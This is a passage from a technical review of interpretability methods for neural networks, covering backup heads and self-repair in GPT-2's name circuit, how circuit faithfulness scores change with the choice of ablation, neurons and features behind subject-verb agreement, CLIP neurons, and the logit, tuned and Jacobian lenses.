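However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most like Name Movers had about the same total effect whether or not the Name Movers were present. The effect of another backup, 10.2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of 11.2 changed from −0.36 to 0.24. These results do not necessarily contradict Gong and colleagues, who reported the direct contribution of all eight backups together. But some of the heads labelled as backups may be weaker Name Movers that are always active.

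### Backups or counterweights

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had taught the model to tolerate missing parts. *The Hydra Effect*, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, found compensation even without dropout, so this is unlikely to be the general explanation. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024 and concluded that it is noisy and probably has no single mechanism. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to normalization. Normalization seems to be a minor factor in the name task, because the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects when Gong and colleagues held its scaling fixed.

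Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation is not a response to damage at all. On their account, some units always oppose the ablated unit, and ablation merely releases that opposition. They studied four language models that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, to −1, its value for the opposite kind of statement. They then measured how much each later unit r supported the correct answer and fitted a straight line:

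E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ

A unit with a negative slope γ_r is a counterweight, which supports the answer less when the core's signal is stronger. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at strengths of 1, 0 and −1. These lines predicted the effects at ½ and −½ fairly well, but they fail at strengths beyond −1. The fit is evidence against the units being dormant until the core fails, since their effects should then stay flat and rise suddenly. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, because the researchers selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

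In the name task, Negative Name Mover 10.7 fits this account well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this head normally hurts the correct answer but slightly helps it once the Name Movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small follow the linear rule, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant, but they measured a contribution of 0.57 from these heads before any ablation, and the backups' response grew steadily as more Name Movers were removed.

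The counterweight account may still be incomplete. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. Suppression by other heads fell almost to zero, as the account predicts, but the backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backups did not reproduce that increase, so the backups must have responded to changes that reached them by other routes.

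A backup head's meaning depends on which account is correct. If the head is dormant, it does almost nothing in the intact model, and a description of its effects has to specify the ablation. If it is a counterweight, it has a role on every input, and the ablation only makes that role visible.

### Scores that change with the ablation

Compensation is one reason why a circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads with their activations on individual baseline sentences, at every word, instead of using averages at selected words. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads then lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit therefore push the output towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. They help when it is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the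 logit difference by 1.44. By the normalized formulas, the same circuit that scored 87% has a faithfulness of 0.61 and a completeness of −0.29 under this method.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define such a test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate units or the connections between them, what value to insert, at which words, whether to destroy the original signal or restore it, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies each made a different combination of these choices.

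Miller and colleagues varied several of these choices for the name circuit. Inserting activations from individual sentences gave lower scores than inserting averages, and ablating at every word gave lower scores than ablating only at the words the circuit specifies. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which used specific connections at specific words, had a median score well over 100%. A score over 100% means the circuit gives the correct name a larger advantage over the other name than the full model does, which can happen when the ablation removes parts that suppress the correct name.

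The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.2 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 0.6. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 86%, but calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 188%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores. Some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still describe many individual sentences badly.

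Miller and colleagues also tested models whose correct circuit is known in advance because a compiler wrote their weights from a short program. One program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in its model carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text of a given length. This connection counts as part of the circuit if its activation is replaced with zero, which destroys the position information, but not if it is replaced with the activation from another text, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the correct answer with the same kind of ablation as the methods used.

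The choice of ablation thus partly defines the behaviour under study. With zero ablation, a circuit for the name task must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, whereas with averages over baseline sentences, the circuit only has to select the right name.

Choosing a more similar baseline sentence doesn't remove the problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, patching in either direction ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in nearly the same order. The correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.51 when they used three unrelated names. But one name still appears twice after the swap, so the test reveals little about the heads that detect repetition, and all four induction heads would drop out of the top 26.

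Some findings hold under any reasonable ablation method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the responsible heads completely removed the extra one, whether the researchers inserted zeros, averages or activations chosen for each example. The choice of method matters most when effects are partial, as in the name circuit.

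### What benchmarks changed

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and summarizes the results in two scores. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that match the full model's performance. Leaving out the Negative Name Movers could improve the first score and worsen the second, so exceeding the model's performance no longer counts as describing the model accurately.

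*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports results for several kinds of ablation. It also tests whether a circuit's score holds when researchers paraphrase the text or build the baseline sentence differently. These comparisons show when a conclusion depends on one of these choices, although they do not determine which ablation is right.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit scored better than all of its random sets, so size alone does not explain the good scores. The test is still weak, because a random set is unlikely to contain any working route from the names to the output. The smaller name circuit that Wang and colleagues built did contain one, and it matched the model closely while leaving out half of the 26 heads.

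## Neurons that make a verb agree with its subject

An attention head is a large unit that can carry several signals at once. MLP neurons are much smaller, but a language model has far too many of them to patch one at a time. Several groups have traced units this small on the same task, subject-verb agreement, so we can compare their methods.

The task is to choose the verb form that matches the subject. In "The athlete that the managers like does", the verb "does" has to match "athlete", although the plural noun "managers" is closer. Researchers call such a misleading noun an attractor. An obvious baseline is the same sentence with "athletes" instead of "athlete". The usual measure is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one.

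### The influence of a single path

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) traced, path by path, how a recurrent network performs the task. Such a network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, the cell state, from each word to the next. Gates control how much of the old state to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. The model had two recurrent layers of 650 neurons each.

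For a baseline, they replaced the subject's word vector with the midpoint between its singular and plural forms, such as "boy" and "boys". The influence of a path p is the product of the derivatives along its connections, averaged over the straight line from the neutral subject to the real one:

Influence(p) = average of ∏ ∂n₂/∂n₁, over the connections n₁ → n₂ in p

Multiplying this by the change in the input gives the path's contribution. By the chain rule, the contributions of all the paths add up to the total change in the output, so conservation holds for paths as well as for inputs. In the toy network, on the line from x1 = x2 = 0 to x1 = x2 = 1, the path from x1 through a has a product of 2 on half of the line, so it contributes 1. The path through b contributes −1.5. The path through a and c has a product of 4 on the last quarter, so it contributes 1. These contributions sum to 0.5,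 the integrated-gradients score of x1.

When a phrase such as "behind the tree" separates the subject from the verb, 6,946 paths through the gates lead from the subject to the output. The path that consistently carried the most positive influence enters the first layer's cell state, moves up to the second layer at the same word, and stays in that layer's cell state until the verb. It carried 10% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones. When the sentence also contained an adverb, there were 41,561 paths, and this one carried 7% for singular subjects and 3% for plural ones.

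Lu and colleagues then divided the part of the path inside the second layer's cell state among its 650 neurons. Neurons 125 and 337 stood out. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had already found the same two by ablation, but concluded that one handled singular subjects and the other plural ones. Lu and colleagues measured influence instead and found that both neurons matter for both kinds of subject. The ablation set activations to zero, which Lu and colleagues suggest may not be a neutral value for every neuron.

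The attractor's influence travels through the same sequence of gates, starting at the attractor's position, and pushes the verb towards the wrong form. To test each path, the researchers fixed the gates outside it at their average activations. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, averaged over singular and plural nouns.

| What remains active | Phrase between subject and verb | Phrase and adverb |
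|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |
| All except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
| All except the other noun's main path | 93% | 99% |

Without the subject's main path, the model's accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model depends on that path. Lu and colleagues also conclude that such paths account for most of the model's handling of number. That is too strong for the subject's path alone, which preserves only about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing the other noun's path improved the model's accuracy, so that path seems to explain many of its mistakes.

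### Searching for paths in BERT

Listing every path in a transformer is impractical. Lu, Wang and colleagues estimated in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) that a six-layer version of BERT has at least a million paths between word positions for a typical sentence. If each step can also go through any attention head or skip the attention layer, there are at least 100 billion paths.

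They worked instead with patterns, which are lists of units that a path must pass through in order, with any route allowed in between. The influence of a pattern is the product of the derivatives from each listed unit to the next, averaged over the same kind of line. Each derivative already includes every route between its two units, so there is no need to list them individually.

The search starts with a pattern that contains only an input word and the output. In the first layer, it tries adding each word position and keeps the one that gives the pattern the most influence, then repeats this for each later layer. It then chooses between the attention heads and the skip connection for each step. For ten words and six layers, there are a million ways to choose the positions, but the search evaluates only about 60 candidates.

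This kind of search can miss the best path. Suppose one position has an influence of 5, spread evenly over five onward paths, and another has an influence of 4 along a single path. The search picks the first position and ends with a path worth 1 instead of 4. For 100 words, Lu and colleagues compared each pattern the search found with 1,000 random ones, and it almost always did better than all of them. Like a comparison with random circuits, this is a weak test, and it does not show that the search comes close to the best pattern.

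The patterns mostly ran through skip connections, which made up about 75% of the attention-or-skip choices. In sentences like "the farmers that the guard likes are young", the subject's number typically stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where an attention head moved it to the verb. The route for the word "that" depended on the subject. After a singular noun, its influence followed the subject's route, as if BERT treated it as a singular pronoun. After a plural noun, its influence reached the subject's position through another head, as a clause marker's might. The researchers acknowledge that such readings need more quantitative support.

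The researchers tested the patterns by setting everything outside them to zero. Patterns of word positions kept accuracy between 96% and 100% on four kinds of agreement sentence, close to the full model's. Choosing the position with the highest conductance in each layer gave 88% to 93%, so following a whole path worked moderately better. When the patterns also specified a single head or skip connection for each step, accuracy fell to between 56% and 70%, so a single detailed path per word leaves out much of what the model uses.

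The high scores are also biased, because the researchers kept only the patterns of words that pushed the model towards the correct answer, which they had to know in advance. This selection removes attractors and other misleading words. On the related task of choosing between "himself" and "herself", the full model was right 73% of the time and the reduced one 99%.

### Estimating every patch at once

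Attribution patching is a faster way to find candidates because it doesn't follow paths at all. It estimates what would happen if a researcher patched each unit with its activation from the other sentence:

Estimated effect = (activation on the other sentence − activation on the original) × gradient of the output with respect to the unit

Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every unit.

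Like gradient times activation, this estimate assumes a constant slope, so in the toy network it also overestimates the effect of lowering a from 1 to 0. It underestimates the effect of patching in the other direction. If the original input is x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and the other input is x1 = x2 = 1, patching a raises y by 4, but the estimate is 2.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched unit in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026). For a single activation that changes by δ, the error is approximately ½M″δ², where M″ is the second derivative, or curvature, of the output measure. This curvature could come from the unit's own activation function or from the rest of the network. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the unit's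 own curvature made it worse.

Zhang and Wang instead calculate the curvature of the whole network with one more backward pass and add it to the estimate. A version that takes five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A single-step correction would not help in the toy network, because the second derivative at a = 1 is zero and the error comes from the corner in c's ReLU, but transformers mostly use smoother functions.

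*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses important units. First, if an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, a small change in its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could redirect the head. The remedy is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only after that point. Second, a unit's large positive and negative effects can nearly cancel. Randomly switching off parts of the backward pass makes missing such a unit less likely.

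These errors can make the estimates useless. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared attribution patching with actual patching on 100 pairs of sentences from the name task. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two methods' results was 0.006.

### Circuits of learned features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used estimates of this kind to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features. They studied agreement in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Attribution patching was accurate for most features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and early in the residual stream. They therefore averaged the gradient at ten points between the two activations, as in the integrated gradients method.

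An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation vector exactly, so a circuit containing only features would leave out whatever the autoencoder missed. Marks and colleagues therefore gave the error, the difference between the real and rebuilt vectors, its own node and score in the circuit. The features and error terms together reproduce the original model exactly, so a high score for an error node shows where the features are missing something important.

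About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma. When the researchers used neurons instead, explaining half of the behaviour took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Ablating a few features also removed the models' ability to do the task, whereas hundreds or thousands of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

But an error node is a whole vector, so counting it as one node makes the feature circuits look smaller than they are. Removing the error nodes from the MLP and attention layers did limited damage, but removing those from the residual stream severely disrupted the models. The team also excluded the first third of each circuit from the test, because units there often respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words.

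The team examined a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 in Gemma to see how the models predict a verb after a relative clause, as in "The girl that the teacher sees has". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start or end of the clause and help move the subject's number to that point. Gemma also has features that track a noun phrase's number until the phrase ends. These small circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so this description covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

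### About 200 neurons in Llama

The comparison with neurons depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues called any single coordinate of an activation vector a neuron, including coordinates of MLP outputs and of the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the units inside the MLP's hidden layer.

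Each hidden neuron has its own nonlinear function, which can lead training to align concepts with individual neurons. Each coordinate of the layer's output is a weighted sum of all the layer's neurons. If one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, its output weights spread that signal over many coordinates. A circuit made of neurons then needs one node for the signal, while a circuit made of output coordinates may need thousands.

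Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence:

- "The parents are"
- "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb belongs to "managers"
- "The athlete that the managers like does"
- "The secretaries near the cars have"

For each kind, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. During the test, they fixed the remaining units at their average activations and measured faithfulness and completeness with the normalized formulas used for the name circuit.

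Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores. The comparison is fair because both kinds of circuit start from the same zero point. The output is a linear function of the hidden activations, so fixing every hidden neuron at its average has exactly the same effect as fixing every output coordinate at its average.

With integrated gradients, hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. The researchers closed this gap by calculating the scores with a new method, RelP. It found about 200 neurons with almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, using one backward pass instead of the ten their version of integrated gradients needed. The test ablates only MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads running, so these neurons do not perform the task alone.

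The results were similar when the researchers ranked units without paired sentences, using zero as the baseline. Hidden neurons also outperformed output coordinates in tests with integrated gradients on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and wider autoencoders did not produce noticeably smaller circuits.

### How RelP conserves attribution

RelP is a form of relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass a network's output backwards and divide it among the units in each layer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues developed it at about the same time as Arora and colleagues, who were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons. RelP replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a modified one. The model runs forwards as usual, but the backward pass treats some values from the forward pass as constants.

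| Operation | Calculation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Divide the stream by its overall size | Treat the size as constant |
| Activation gate | g × σ(g) | Treat σ(g) as constant |
| Attention | Add up values multiplied by attention weights | Treat the attention weights as constant |
| Product of two signals | Multiply one by the other | Halve the gradient to each |

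Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The last rule is necessary because each hidden neuron in Llama multiplies two signals. One signal, g, passes through the activation gate, and the other, u, does not:

h = g × σ(g) × u

Suppose g = 2 and u = 3. Then σ(g) is about 0.88 and h is about 5.28. Multiplying each signal by its true gradient gives 6.54 for g and 5.28 for u, a total of about 11.8. Treating σ(g) as constant reduces the score of g to 5.28, but the total is still twice h, because each signal's score equals the whole product. The half rule assigns 2.64 to each signal, so the scores add up to h. Without this rule, a contribution would double each time it passed through an MLP layer.

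Normalization has the opposite problem. If a stream contains only the numbers 3 and 4, their root mean square is about 3.54, so normalization turns the first number into 0.85. Multiplying each number by its true gradient gives scores of 0.54 and −0.54, which add up to zero. The scores always cancel because scaling all the numbers in the stream by the same factor leaves the normalized result unchanged. Holding the divisor constant instead gives the first number a score of 0.85, the full result, and the second a score of 0.

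Arora and colleagues prove that these rules conserve attribution when scores start from zero, but the proof does not extend to pairs of sentences. For example, if g and u are both 1 in the other sentence, h falls from 5.28 to 0.73, a change of 4.55, but multiplying the differences in g and u by the RelP coefficients gives a total of 3.08. Support for the paired agreement scores therefore has to come from the ablation tests, not from conservation.

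The evidence for RelP from other tests is mostly favourable. Its correlation with actual patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was greatest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. On the MIB benchmark, RelP and ordinary attribution patching had the same average error, 0.08. For Llama, this benchmark tests connections between whole heads and MLP layers, so RelP's advantage may depend on the kind of unit.

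### What the agreement neurons respond to

Arora and colleagues also examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". At the subject and the word after it, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and tended to encode whether the noun was singular or plural. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last noun before the verb, the important neurons were in the late layers and related more to the form of the coming verb. One in layer 29 responds just before forms of "to be".

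An automatic system had already described each neuron based on the texts that activate it most strongly, but its descriptions often missed the neuron's role in agreement. For example, the description of neuron 13476 in layer 30 mentions names of scholars. The researchers noticed that this neuron responds at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino", where two names joined by "and" form a plural subject. The neuron's role in agreement makes it more plausible that it detects plural subjects of this kind, because they need a plural verb.

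These neurons do not detect number cleanly, however. Since u can be negative, a hidden neuron in Llama can have strong negative activations as well as strong positive ones, and the two may have different causes. Neuron 13476 has negative activations on plural nouns and verbs in languages other than English. Another neuron in layer 30 has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative activations on some Russian nouns and pronouns.

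### Neurons against learned features

These results weaken one of the main arguments for learned features, that circuits of neurons are too large. Marks and colleagues needed 50,000 neurons in Gemma largely because of the coordinates they chose. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error and the need to train an autoencoder for each layer and retrain it when the model changes. Arora and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of learned feature compare it with hidden MLP neurons.

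But a small circuit may still be hard to interpret. Volunteers and paid raters can judge a unit only by the activity they see. The crowdworkers in Marks and colleagues' study found features much easier to interpret than neurons, but those were not hidden MLP neurons, so the ratings don't show whether features are easier to interpret than those. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison is more relevant, and it favoured transcoder features, though not at the highest activations.

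The agreement task is also an easy case for small circuits, because the paired sentences differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural and the output measure compares two forms of one verb. Arora and colleagues found interpretable groups of neurons on other tasks, including a question about state capitals, but the size comparison with features comes only from the agreement task.

A neuron count also leaves out the many connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for the important ones by starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and scoring up to 500,000 connections per example. The best method estimated direct effects by blocking routes through other MLP layers. It exceeded 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections, far more than a person could read. The researchers acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many to interpret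 without grouping them and describing the groups automatically.

### When the backward pass is not the true gradient

RelP's scores are exact for a simplified model in which the attention weights, gates and normalization are held fixed. That model gives the same output as the original on the sentence being studied, but it can respond differently to changes. A RelP score therefore describes how a unit's activation contributed to this particular output, and does not directly measure how the original model's output would change if the activation were different.

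Scores that conserve the total can still differ from the effects of removal. Applied to the toy network at x1 = x2 = 1, the same approach treats c's ReLU as a constant factor of 1, so y = 6a − 3b − 2. The scores are 6 for a, −3 for b and −2 for the constant, which add up to y = 1. Yet removing a lowers y by 4, not 6. Many other divisions would also conserve the total. For example, the half rule could be replaced by one that gives one signal a third of the credit and the other two-thirds, though an equal split matches what integrated gradients gives for a simple product with a baseline of zero.

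None of this is a serious problem for choosing which neurons to keep. Arora and colleagues tested their circuits by ablating neurons in the original model, so poor scores would have shown up as poor circuits. It becomes a problem when someone uses the scores to describe what a neuron does, because the scores may leave out parts of its effect.

The largest omission is probably what determines where heads attend. RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it credits a neuron for the information that a head moves, but not for influencing where the head attends. The S-Inhibition heads in the name circuit work mainly by changing where later heads attend, so RelP would miss most of their effect. In "The athlete that the managers like does", RelP can trace the singular verb back to "athlete", but it can't explain why the heads attended to "athlete" and not to "managers". Explaining that requires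 patching the heads' queries and keys, or a backward pass that lets the attention weights change.

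## Internal states described by what they lead a model to say

In the agreement studies, the researchers knew which outputs to compare because the task was a choice between two verb forms. Someone who finds an unfamiliar unit has no such pair to start from. But people can read the tokens that a language model scores, so its outputs have known meanings, as the shading network's did. A researcher can therefore describe a unit, or the whole residual stream at some position, by the tokens it makes more likely, whatever caused it. This is difficult because a language model, unlike the shading network, has layers between the unit and the logits.

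### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The simplest approach is to skip those layers. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes the residual stream h at some layer and applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix W_U to it:

logit lens(h) = W_U norm(h)

This gives one score per token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. *J-Space* (2026), an article by an outside commentator, shows the result for Gemma 3 4B, a language model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the top tokens were tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" isn't in the prompt and would be a poor next word, so it looks like an intermediate step towards "eight".

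The logit lens works fairly well in late layers because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and few additions remain. Earlier in the model, it can fail because later layers move information from one direction to another. Suppose the stream holds only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the logit for "cat" and the second as the logit for "dog". The one remaining layer adds three times the second number to the first, then sets the second to zero. If the stream is (0, 1), the logit lens gives "dog", but the layer changes the stream to (3, 0), so the model outputs "cat".

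*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for the openly available language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also describes "representational drift", where different layers represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for drift with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. Such a map captures correlations, which may not reflect causes. In the toy network, units a and b always have the same activation, so fitting a map from activations to y could not show which of them raises y.

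### Neurons that act through later attention heads

The logit lens, applied to a single neuron's output weights, gives the neuron's direct effect on each logit. This effect can be too small to be useful, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. CLIP is an image model trained on images and their captions. One part turns an image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching images and texts close together. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of sentences such as "A photo of a dog". The output for an image is therefore a vector that can be compared with any text, rather than a list of logits.

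The image part is a transformer that splits a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has an extra position, the class token. Multiplying the class token's final stream by a matrix P gives the image's vector. A neuron at a patch can affect that vector only if a later attention head moves its signal to the class token. The direct effects of MLP layers, which don't pass through any head, are almost the same for every image. Ablating a neuron is also uninformative, because many other neurons carry the same information and make up for the loss.

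Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated a neuron's second-order effect, the part that passes through one later attention head and then goes straight to the output. For an image I, it is the sum, over all later heads and all positions i, of

(pᵢ × aᵢ) × (P W w)

pᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, aᵢ is the share of the head's attention that the class token gives to that position, w holds the neuron's output weights, and W is the matrix the head applies to the information it copies. If the activation is 2 at a patch that gets a quarter of a head's attention, the neuron adds 0.5 × P W w through that head. The first bracket depends on the image, while the second depends only on the weights, like the fixed connection strengths between transcoder features.

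Replacing all the second-order effects of layer 9's neurons with their averages lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages lowered it only to 52.3%, although this removes the neurons' contributions by every route. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. But the calculation of second-order effects leaves out the later MLP layers, so some of the difference could instead come from those layers always counteracting these neurons, as Ahmad and colleagues proposed for language models.

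Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and its effects pointed mostly in one direction. Replacing every effect in a layer with a fixed direction for each neuron, multiplied by a number for each image, lost almost no accuracy. Since this direction lies in the space that images and texts share, a weighted sum of a few text vectors can approximate it. For neuron 4 in layer 9, the leading words included "snowy" and "frost". For neuron 2914, they included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", so this neuron combines boats with road vehicles. Accuracy approached its original level only with 128 texts per neuron, so a list of four words leaves out much of what a neuron does.

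The descriptions also helped to predict mistakes. The team looked for words that important neurons wrongly associated with a class, then had an image generator add the things those words named to pictures of another class. Of 100 generated pictures of dogs, CLIP misclassified 22.7 as deer on average, compared with 6.3 when the descriptions were based on total effects and 0.3 when the neurons were chosen at random. For four other pairs of classes, CLIP misclassified only 5 to 8 pictures in 100, still more than with any of the alternatives.

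The formula treats the attention shares as fixed, so it misses neurons that change where later heads attend. RelP has the same omission. Gandelsman and colleagues also did not study how neurons affect one another.

### Features labelled by the words they promote

In automatic labelling, another language model, the explainer, usually describes the texts that activate a feature most strongly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with two methods that start from the output of the model being studied.

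The first, vocabulary projection, applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. It needs only one matrix multiplication but covers only the direct effect. The second, token change, runs the model on 32 random passages with and without the feature fixed at a high activation, and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most. This captures the total effect, though at an activation the feature may rarely reach on its own.

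The team tested every description in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

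Descriptions based on activating texts did better than those based on outputs on the input test but worse on the output test, often by wide margins. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence, or joining the finished descriptions, usually did best on both tests. For autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B, these combinations improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%. However, a more elaborate method that writes several descriptions from activating texts and keeps the best one stayed slightly ahead on the input test.

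These are modest standards. The input test requires only a difference in the right direction, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. In that test, the judge matched at best about 66% of descriptions to their effects for features of the residual stream, and 45% to 50% for features of MLP layers.

One feature activates on texts about business and competition, and it promotes words related to war. Only the two facts together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the output description was more general, and for 13 there was no clear relation.

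Descriptions of a feature's outputs can also help find inputs that activate it. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders are "dead", meaning no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based tokens and descriptions to write prompts for 1,850 dead features. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that opens a text, and far fewer were full sentences. The results are therefore weak evidence that these features do anything in ordinary text.

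Vocabulary projection did worse in early layers, where the logit lens is also weak. Neither output method can easily describe a feature that words do not express, such as one that tracks a token's position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish the words a feature promotes from those it suppresses. Under that simplification, units a and b of the toy network could get the same input description and the same output description.

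### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It still describes a state by a list of tokens, but it estimates what the remaining layers would do to the state. They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h(final, t′) be the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The Jacobian ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t) is a table of gradients, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two streams. The lens uses the average of these tables:

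J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. The result is a single matrix for each layer. To read a state, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, and the highest-scoring tokens are the description. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the stream unchanged. In the example with "cat" and "dog", J_ℓ turns (0, 1) into (3, 0), so the Jacobian lens correctly gives "cat". On the prompt about webs in *J-Space*, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, several layers before the logit lens did.

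Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts because a gradient from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word in a certain state with how it uses that state in that particular text. Suppose that strengthening some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every context. In one context out of 100, the text is a question about how many legs the animal has, and there the same change also raises the logit of "8" by 5. A lens built from that context alone would rank "8" first. Averaged over all 100 contexts, the effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.05 for "8", so the description becomes "spider".

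Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In the most technical response, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes that ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000 and that even one gives respectable results. This doesn't make averaging unnecessary, because a single 128-token prompt contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over.

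He also points out that most of the measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting later tokens. Versions of the lens restricted to a single output position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, although Gurnee and colleagues found them easier to read in earlier layers. Later tokens matter because a model often retrieves information before using it. After "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later in the text.

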